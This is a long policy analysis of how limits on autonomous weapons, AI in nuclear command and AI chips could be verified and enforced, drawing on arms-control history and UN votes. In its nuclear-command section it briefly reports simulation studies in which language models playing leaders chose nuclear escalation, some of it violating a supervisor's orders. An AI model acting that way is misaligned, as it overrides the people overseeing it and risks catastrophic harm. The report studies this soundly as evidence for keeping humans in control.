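Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features that are visible from outside, such as a weapon's size, weight or payload. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones under five kilograms because armies can release them in large numbers against people. Inspectors could weigh drones at the factory, and investigators could identify banned ones from wreckage, without reading any software. But the treaty would also ban small drones that a soldier steers all the way to the target, and armies find those very useful.

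Lamberth and Scharre also suggest restricting computing hardware. In a weapon, this could mean limiting the processor's computing power. An army couldn't get around that limit with a software update; it would have to fit a new chip to every drone. But drones also need processors to fly and navigate, and cheap processors keep improving.

The easier a limit on features is to check, the more human-controlled weapons it is likely to forbid. This makes the limit less attractive, since arms control most often succeeds for weapons that aren't especially valuable, according to Lamberth and Scharre.

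A ban on certain uses would leave more weapons legal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two such rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present or coming close. The other would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers one day would not be a permitted target, because it might be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon struck.

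Both rules concern who or what a weapon hit, which investigators can often establish afterwards from bodies, wreckage and satellite pictures. They still have to show that the weapon chose the target itself, and its behaviour gives only indirect evidence of that. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a drone was acting autonomously. They then learn that it followed a moving car despite heavy jamming, which 90% of autonomous drones of this type could do but only 10% of remotely controlled ones. The chance that it was autonomous rises to 69%. This would justify asking questions but not, by itself, imposing sanctions.

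Of the two rules, the ban on targeting people looks stronger. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, armies have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Attempts to confine indiscriminate weapons to military targets have worked poorly. Accidents can also destroy a restriction on use. In August 1940, German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides' restraint over bombing cities collapsed. If an autonomous weapon misidentified a crowd and attacked it, the victims' government might well doubt that it was an accident.

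### Duties to test, review and decide

Most of the draft rules discussed in Geneva cover how armies should develop and operate autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS, states should review each weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and reduce bias in its data. They should also exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates.

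A verifier could ask for legal reviews, test reports, training records and operating manuals, and could also watch a test or interview operators. This evidence could show that an army has a serious procedure, but not that soldiers followed it in battle or that the army fielded the same version of a weapon it had tested. An army would probably keep its test results secret, but it might disclose the date of each review and a hash of the software version it approved. If someone later captured a weapon, investigators could check its software against the hash, although the captor might have altered the software.

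Proof that a human approved an attack may also be weak evidence of human judgement. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes an American missile strike that destroyed an Iranian elementary school in February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The paper cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, an AI intelligence system that still listed the school as a military site. Wan and colleagues argue that the people involved had in effect deferred to the system. A rule that required only human approval could permit such an attack.

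The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to preserve better evidence in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack with a remotely operated weapon, the army would record the information the operator had and the decisions people made. It would keep the record secret but seal it with a cryptographic commitment, a hash that an international body could hold. After a suspicious attack, that body could ask for the record and check it against the hash. Later proposals for checking a data centre's stored traffic use much the same principle.

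Sealing records with a hash would reveal almost nothing until someone opened a record, and would prevent an army from fabricating one weeks later. But a matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the army sealed it. A soldier could press an "approve" button after the drone had chosen its target, just to create a record of approval. A short deadline for sealing records would leave less time to fabricate them, but might be hard to meet during a battle.

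An army could also omit an attack. If the other side counted 500 drone strikes and the treaty body held 450 hashes, 50 strikes would need an explanation. The other side might have counted some strikes twice, or mistaken artillery fire or another armed group's attacks for the army's drone strikes. It would also have a reason to exaggerate.

Accurate records could show that an operator's approval of strikes was only a formality, which outside observers could not learn from wreckage. If one operator approved 120 strikes in an hour, each decision took 30 seconds on average. Investigators could also see what information the operator had in that time and whether the operator ever refused a strike.

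The treaty body could also inspect a random sample of attack records. If 5% of recorded attacks lacked a real human decision, and the records always showed this, inspecting 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack. But 60 records from a current war would show an enemy a lot about what the army's sensors can see and how it chooses targets. Neutral investigators could examine the records in secret, or the parties could agree to wait until the fighting ended, though waiting would do little to restrain the army during the war.

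Engagement records seem the most promising of the checks that leave remotely operated weapons legal. They work best for an army that wants to prove its innocence. If an army refuses to open a record, other governments can draw conclusions from the refusal, but they won't know what happened.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch

The central demand for nuclear weapons is that a person must decide whether to use them. Fujimoto and Benz describe a study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later study of 12 newer models, the simulations included nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. These simulations are weak evidence about real command systems, but they are a good reason not to give a model control of a launch.

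An outsider has few ways to check limits on AI in nuclear command. A government can publish its doctrine, describe its chain of command and let foreign officers watch an exercise. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what happens between a warning and a launch order. Inspectors would have to examine the command system itself, and no nuclear power is likely to accept that, because what they learned could help an enemy disable the system.

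Military command systems can stay hidden from the public for years. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to make nuclear retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership, entered service in the mid-1980s, but the Western public learned about it only in the 1990s. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision to launch, but foreign governments could not confirm this by inspection.

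AI can also influence a nuclear decision without making it. Fujimoto and Benz report that the US Defense Department plans to connect nuclear command with a wider system in which AI organises and analyses incoming information for commanders. If a president had ten minutes to respond and relied on an AI system's account of the attack, the president would still make the decision, but perhaps not very independently.

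States have some reason to comply with limits on military AI even without inspections, because few leaders want software to start a nuclear war. The temptation to let software make the launch decision is greatest for a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024. Officials can cite such declarations as a standard within their own governments, but the declarations don't prove to a rival that a state is complying.

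All three Western nuclear powers nevertheless voted against the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. Their votes don't show that they had abandoned their earlier promise on launch decisions, because the resolution also called for human control and oversight of the wider command, control and communications systems.

### What governments have voted for

The first three votes in the table come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which lists the opponents of each text. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the result and the opponents for the October 2026 vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

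| Text | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, UK, US |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
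| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |

The 2025 text on military AI only arranged informal discussions in Geneva. About as many states supported the text on autonomous weapons in 2026 as in 2025, but its request became stronger. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish a set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 the committee called on them to "advance to negotiations". China abstained both times.

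The CCW's parties met in November 2026 with several proposals before them. The United States wanted a non-binding document because states could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Seven other states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed allowing two years.

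| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision of November 2026 | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

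Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president said, so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, but they must work by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block that recommendation. The mandate still goes further than the one from 2023, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The parties couldn't adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference, 日本時事新聞 reports.

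The drafts offer little help to a verifier. The December 2025 text has no clause on verification or inspection. Its closest provisions require each state to investigate its own incidents and encourage states to share their legal-review practices. According to the ICRC, by August 2026 the draft also required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final September report dropped both requirements, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The traceability requirement might have given negotiators a basis for demanding engagement records.

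日本時事新聞's detailed account of the November decision mentions no provision for verification. The experts are to consider measures that would help states implement the law, so someone could raise verification there. But if states won't agree that armies must be able to trace what their own weapons did, they seem unlikely to agree to show the results to other countries.

### A treaty without the objectors

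Wan and colleagues argue that willing states should write their own treaty without waiting for consensus. Their model is the Oslo Process, which a group of states launched in 2007 after talks on cluster munitions stalled in the CCW. The participants committed to a goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included campaign groups. They produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Wan and colleagues say 111 states have signed. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since. Even so, Wan and colleagues think the treaty has damaged the reputation of states that use these weapons.

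A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would have many potential members. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Such a treaty wouldn't necessarily need an inspectorate. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions require states to be open about eliminating their stockpiles, but not to admit inspectors.

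One objection to a treaty outside the CCW is that the most important states wouldn't join. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, Japan would accept restrictions that didn't apply to its neighbours' weapons. The CCW can't solve this problem either, because its protocols bind only the states that join them. Its 1995 ban on blinding lasers, often cited as a success, had 111 members in May 2026, fewer than the convention itself. By leaving the CCW, treaty supporters would mainly lose the chance to work with the military powers on a text those powers might later accept.

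A more serious objection is that the cluster-munitions ban relies on evidence that autonomous weapons don't leave. An unexploded bomblet is recognisable, and anyone who finds one can photograph it. If journalists can establish which army dropped it, they can embarrass that army. The wreckage of a drone doesn't show whether a person or software chose its target, so a government can say that an operator did and wait for press attention to fade.

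This favours a short treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people, rather than a long one full of testing duties. Members could at least destroy such weapons and stop buying them, and foreign suppliers would lose some customers. The treaty would do little to restrain Russia or the United States directly. Members could also try out engagement records in their own armies to learn what the records cost and how often they fail. But armies that trust each other have fewer secrets to protect and less reason to cheat, so a successful trial between Austria and Ireland would be only modest evidence that the records could work between the United States and Russia.

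## What has happened to states caught breaking arms agreements

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published the article "After Detection—What?". Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that detection deters a state only if it also fears the consequences. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

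In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé examined four possible consequences of a detected breach: a reaction from world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go beyond this. He expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He thought the injured government might let a breach pass to protect policies it cared about more.

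Restoring the old situation is a weak deterrent, because the violator ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Suppose it gains 10 if nobody notices and nothing if somebody does. Even a 90% chance of detection leaves an expected gain of 1, so cheating is still worthwhile. A penalty of slightly more than 1 when it is caught would erase that gain. If the chance of detection is only 30%, the penalty has to exceed 23.

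Iklé wrote that to punish a violation, governments must be ready for a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

We can judge how often governments have been ready to respond to a breach only from agreements on older weapons. In each case, it matters how the breach was discovered, who judged it, what followed and whether the limits were observed again.

### North Korea and Syria

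North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon site, and the chemistry suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two places that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. When the agency demanded to see them in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board found it in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

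Up to that point the procedure had worked well. The outcome then depended on the United States, which pressed for sanctions, considered bombing Yongbyon and, in October 1994, reached the Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, thought sanctions had been instrumental in North Korea's decision.

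Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a different route to the bomb, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions after the test, and North Korea has since carried out five more nuclear tests.

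Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under threat of force. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was a party to the 1925 protocol against using poison gas. The United States prepared air strikes, Russia proposed disarmament instead, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. By June 2014 the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country under the supervision of the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate.

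Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program. Its forces went on to use chlorine and, in 2017, sarin again. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2018 the Chemical Weapons Convention's members responded by voting to let OPCW staff identify those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. A majority of members could therefore keep impartial investigations going, but the punishment they could impose was tiny compared with what President Assad thought he gained from the weapons. American missile strikes in 2017 and joint strikes with Britain and France in 2018 did not bring Syria into full compliance either. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

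Distance may explain some of the weak response. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating didn't threaten them.

### Russia and the missile treaties

The INF treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it, and their inspections of each other's sites ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) dates the discovery of Russia's forbidden missile tests to 2012. The evidence came from American intelligence. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of violations.

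No outside body could rule on the dispute, and neither government could outvote the other in the treaty's joint commission. In 2019 both suspended their obligations and the United States withdrew. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had forbidden. This was restoration in Iklé's sense, and it did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had complained since 2007 that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, so losing the treaty may not have been much of a punishment.

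New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, lost its inspections years before its term ended in February 2026. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia refused to resume inspections after the pandemic and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia refused publicly, so no detection was needed. The United States responded by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries said they would still keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but neither could any longer confirm this by visiting the other's bases.

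Neither side seems to have wanted a sudden build-up, so some restraint continued after the procedure ended. That restraint depended on monitoring by satellites, which can't count the warheads inside a missile.

### Germany and Iraq

The victors of the First World War limited Germany to an army of 100,000 and banned it from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied officers inspected German factories and barracks until 1927. They found many evasions, but Germany also trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. The Allies had leverage while their troops occupied the Rhineland. In January 1925 they postponed their withdrawal from the Cologne zone because Germany had not disarmed as promised, and they left a year later, after Germany made concessions.

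The last occupying troops left Germany in 1930. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. The League of Nations condemned him in April, but in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% the size of its own. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, nobody forced them out, even though the states that could have enforced the limits were still stronger than Germany.

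*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite regular IAEA inspections, because the inspectors had concentrated on sites that Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had much less room to evade. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, sent in inspectors with wide powers, and kept a trade embargo in place. Iraq hid documents and blocked visits, and it admitted to making biological weapons only in 1995. Even so, by most accounts the inspectors destroyed more of its forbidden weapons than the wartime bombing had.

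The pressure became harder to sustain. The embargo on Iraq caused great hardship, and American officials suggested that it would last as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, which left him little to gain by complying. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and didn't return for four years.

In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, made hundreds of visits and found no active programme. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. Their own search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

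So the coercion of the 1990s had largely succeeded, but the governments that applied it didn't know. Iraq was partly to blame, since it had destroyed weapons without witnesses and Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have some. But inspectors were in the country and had asked for more time. Their inspections could have corrected the mistake, but the United States, as the strongest state, was free to ignore the process.

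### Iran

Iran has faced almost every kind of enforcement. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the agency's board referred it to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. Unknown attackers also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

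In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted close inspection and limits on enrichment, and six powers agreed to lift sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. On paper, the deal also kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions. Under a procedure diplomats called "snapback", any participant could complain to the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution.

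The snapback provision in the Iran nuclear deal gave little protection against a participant that walked away. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept to the limits, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant, Iran began to enrich uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

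The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June and hit the sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan. A second war started on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

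The strikes seem to have stopped work at the plants they damaged. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild them. But the agency has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this figure describes the past stock, not the current one, and that a failure to verify the stock isn't evidence that Iran has diverted it.

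The attack also stopped inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about the plant on 12 June, and the inspectors were due there the following day. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that, as of November 2026, they still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Apart from a visit that month to the Bushehr power plant, inspectors have had no access to Iran's nuclear facilities since the first war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions are met. He suspected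 that the agency's request was meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Whether or not he believed that, a bombed state has a reason to keep inspectors out, because their report would help the other side choose its next targets.

Earlier strikes on nuclear sites had mixed results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret programme. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. It is too early to tell whether Iran will respond more like Iraq or Syria.

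### Warships between near-equals

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries limited their battleships and aircraft carriers to avoid an expensive arms race. For every five tons the United States and Britain could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The treaty had no court, no agreed penalty and no provision for inspections. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the signatories may have relied on their own ability to watch large ships being built.

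The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty lasted 14 years. Navies kept competing in cruisers, which the treaty let them build in any number, until a 1930 agreement limited those too. Japan's leaders increasingly resented being allowed less warship tonnage than Britain and the United States. When Japan failed to win equality, it gave notice and let the limits expire at the end of 1936. There was no major secret breach for the other parties to punish.

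Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement with an "escalator clause", which let them raise their own limits if Japan stayed out. They used it in 1938, when Japan wouldn't say how large its new battleships were, and raised the maximum size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clause made it easy for them to respond together but did not restrain Japan, which was already building ships of more than 60,000 tons.

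### The cases compared

| Case | How the breach came to light | Who judged it | What followed | Did restraint return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–1936 | Allied inspectors; later Hitler's own announcement | The Allies, then the League of Nations | A delayed troop withdrawal, then only condemnation | Partly in the 1920s, not after 1933 |
| Naval limits, 1922–1936 | Japan gave open notice | Nobody | The others raised their own limits | No |
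| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Inspectors, documents, defectors | The Security Council; in 2003, the US and Britain | Inspections, embargo, bombing, invasion | Yes, before the invasion |
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Inspectors' samples and US satellites | The IAEA's board | A deal, then sanctions after a nuclear test | Plutonium work stopped for eight years |
| Iran, 2002–2026 | An exile group, then inspectors | The IAEA's board | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal, two wars | Yes, from 2016 to 2019; unknown now |
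| Syria, 2013–2024 | Victims, journalists, UN and OPCW investigators | UN and OPCW investigators | Threatened strikes, disarmament, real strikes, loss of vote | Partly |
| INF treaty, 2012–2019 | US intelligence | Each side for itself | Both sides left | No |
| New START, 2022–2026 | Russia refused inspections openly | Each side for itself | Retaliation over visas | Both sides said they kept to the numbers |

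The record is better on detecting violations than on punishing them. Baker finds that the strongest verification system of each type used in nuclear arms control had no known major failure and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Violations that stayed hidden can't be counted. The weaker systems before them did fail. Iraq's near success in developing nuclear weapons led governments to give the IAEA much better means of looking for undeclared sites.

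Outsiders often supplied the first clue. Exiles exposed Iran's nuclear programme, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Wasil and colleagues say the Biological Weapons Convention failed to detect. Inspectors were most useful for turning clues into findings that other governments would accept. By contrast, Roberts wrote in 2001 that many American allies already doubted Washington's evidence, partly because the United States had failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. The Iraq war must have strengthened those doubts.

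### Forty-four attempts

These eight cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often arms control fails. Scharre and Lamberth assembled a wider set, based largely on Scharre's doctoral thesis, that runs from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to New START. For each measure, they recorded what it restricted, whether it was legally binding, why states wanted it, and whether it succeeded. They count a measure as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even for a limited time or with some violations.

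The list has 44 entries. Scharre and Lamberth give no verdict on three ancient ones. Of the other 41, they rate 29 (about 71%) as at least partly successful. Six failed outright, and six were short-lived or later collapsed.

They explain the pattern by how much states wanted a limit and how practical it was. A weapon's military value mattered most. States readily gave up blinding lasers and weapons on the moon, but the crossbow spread even though two popes condemned it. Simple limits also held up better. During the Second World War, every army could understand the rule "no gas", and armies mostly kept to it on the battlefield.

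States also had to be able to comply. The rules of naval war required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning was easy to ram or shell, and it had no room for the ship's crew. Germany followed the rules at the start of both world wars and then abandoned them.

Limits tended to hold better when only a few states had to agree. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, which usually makes a limit fragile, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime. Three agreements that held during the Cold War, on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe, collapsed later. In the first two cases, one party had begun to worry about countries the treaty didn't bind.

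A limit on frontier compute could have a lower chance of success than the survey's 71%, because the survey covers only attempted restrictions and, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, states choose their treaties. Suppose states try to restrict 20 weapons of little value and succeed with 18, then try to restrict 10 valuable ones and succeed with 3. The overall success rate is 70%, but the rate for valuable weapons is 30%. Even 30% would be too high for a weapon so valuable that nobody had tried to restrict it.

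The total also depends on what counts as one attempt. Scharre and Lamberth list weapons on the moon and weapons of mass destruction in space separately, although the same treaty bans both, but they group five agreements on long-range nuclear weapons into a single entry. They illustrate their conditions for success with much the same cases they derived them from, so they haven't tested the conditions on new cases. The survey also barely covers coercion. It leaves out Versailles and the disarmament of Iraq, where victors imposed the limits, so it can't show whether agreed limits last longer than imposed ones.

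### Procedure, power or both

Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria each returned to at least partial compliance for some years. In all four, foreign inspectors worked inside the country while stronger states threatened or applied serious penalties. In three, the violator also got something for complying: fuel and reactors for North Korea, relief from sanctions for Iran, and an escape from air strikes for Syria. Iraq was promised an end to the embargo, but that promise became less and less believable.

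Inspections and investigations mostly produced only findings when no outside pressure backed them. The IAEA proved that North Korea had made a false declaration, and the OPCW's investigators named the Syrian units responsible for chemical attacks, but neither agency could make the government stop. Military force used without such procedures did more damage to the violator but left the country using it badly informed. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that no longer existed, and it bombed Iran's enrichment plants but can't be sure where the uranium went.

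The record therefore supports a combination, though it covers only four cases and each success was incomplete. North Korea and Syria kept something hidden. In Iran's case, the stronger side abandoned a deal that was working. An arrangement that relies on a powerful state to punish violations also needs that state to stop punishing when the other side complies, and none of these agreements could guarantee that it would.

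### How much carries over to chips

All four states were much weaker than the countries pressing them, and none was yet a nuclear power. Their experience is a fair guide to what might happen if a middle-sized country hid a data centre. If the suspect were China or the United States, the naval limits, the INF treaty and New START would be closer precedents. In those cases nobody could impose a heavy penalty, and a state that broke or left the agreement mainly risked the other side abandoning its own restraint.

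Enforcement on the old timetable would also be far too slow for AI. Five years passed between the American accusation and the end of the INF treaty, long enough for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s to complete six successive training runs of 10^26 FLOP. North Korea's first nuclear test came more than 13 years after the IAEA demanded an inspection, which gave diplomats several chances to try again.

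Force may also achieve less against AI. A data centre, like an enrichment plant, is large, expensive and easy to destroy once found. But an attacker who bombed it after a model had been trained still wouldn't know where the copies were, as with Iran's missing uranium.

Countries could respond to a violation faster under a compute agreement than under a missile treaty. After the INF treaty ended, the United States had to develop and build new missiles before it could match Russia's. A country that had kept its data centres under a compute agreement could resume training within days. An escalator clause, which would let the other parties raise their caps by an agreed amount if one party exceeded its cap, could therefore take effect almost at once, without the parties first settling who was at fault.

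This can deter a state that also benefits from the agreement, although Iklé would have called it restoration and expected it to deter nobody. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, undetected cheating 30, and a return to unrestricted racing nothing. A detected violator then loses the 10 it had, so a chance of detection above 67% deters it without further punishment. But if the violator has already gained 10 by the time the others respond, cheating is still the better choice at any chance of detection below 100%.

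## How far control of chip supply gives lasting leverage

The American chip controls, which began in October 2022, are the longest trial so far of AI enforcement by a dominant power. Their target, China, is nearly America's equal, unlike Iraq or Syria. But Washington has never offered to lift the controls if China limited its AI, so they mainly test whether denying chips can keep computing power from a rival. Whether denial could also push a rival into restraint has to be inferred from how China has reacted.

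### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for calculation speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the connection test with a test of performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

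| Date | American decision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for the most powerful AI chips and for chipmaking tools | Nvidia sells China chips with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Changes the performance test | Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Chinese companies draw on stockpiles |
| January–May 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Framework, then drops it | None needed; officials never enforced it |
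| April–summer 2025 | Blocks the H20, then lets sales resume | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | Beijing restricts imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of chips in other countries | Beijing promises countermeasures |

The January 2026 change came closest to a policy of selling chips on conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips roughly as powerful as the H200. Shipments of a product to China may be at most half the number shipped to American customers. An American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The conditions don't limit the size of the buyer's training runs.

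By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. About 600,000 H200s were later sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report relayed in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

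The November 2026 rule covers renting chips as well as shipping them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by how many bits each number uses. For an H100, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 chips.

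At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A rule written to slow China down is therefore at nearly the same scale as the limit in the MIRI treaty draft.

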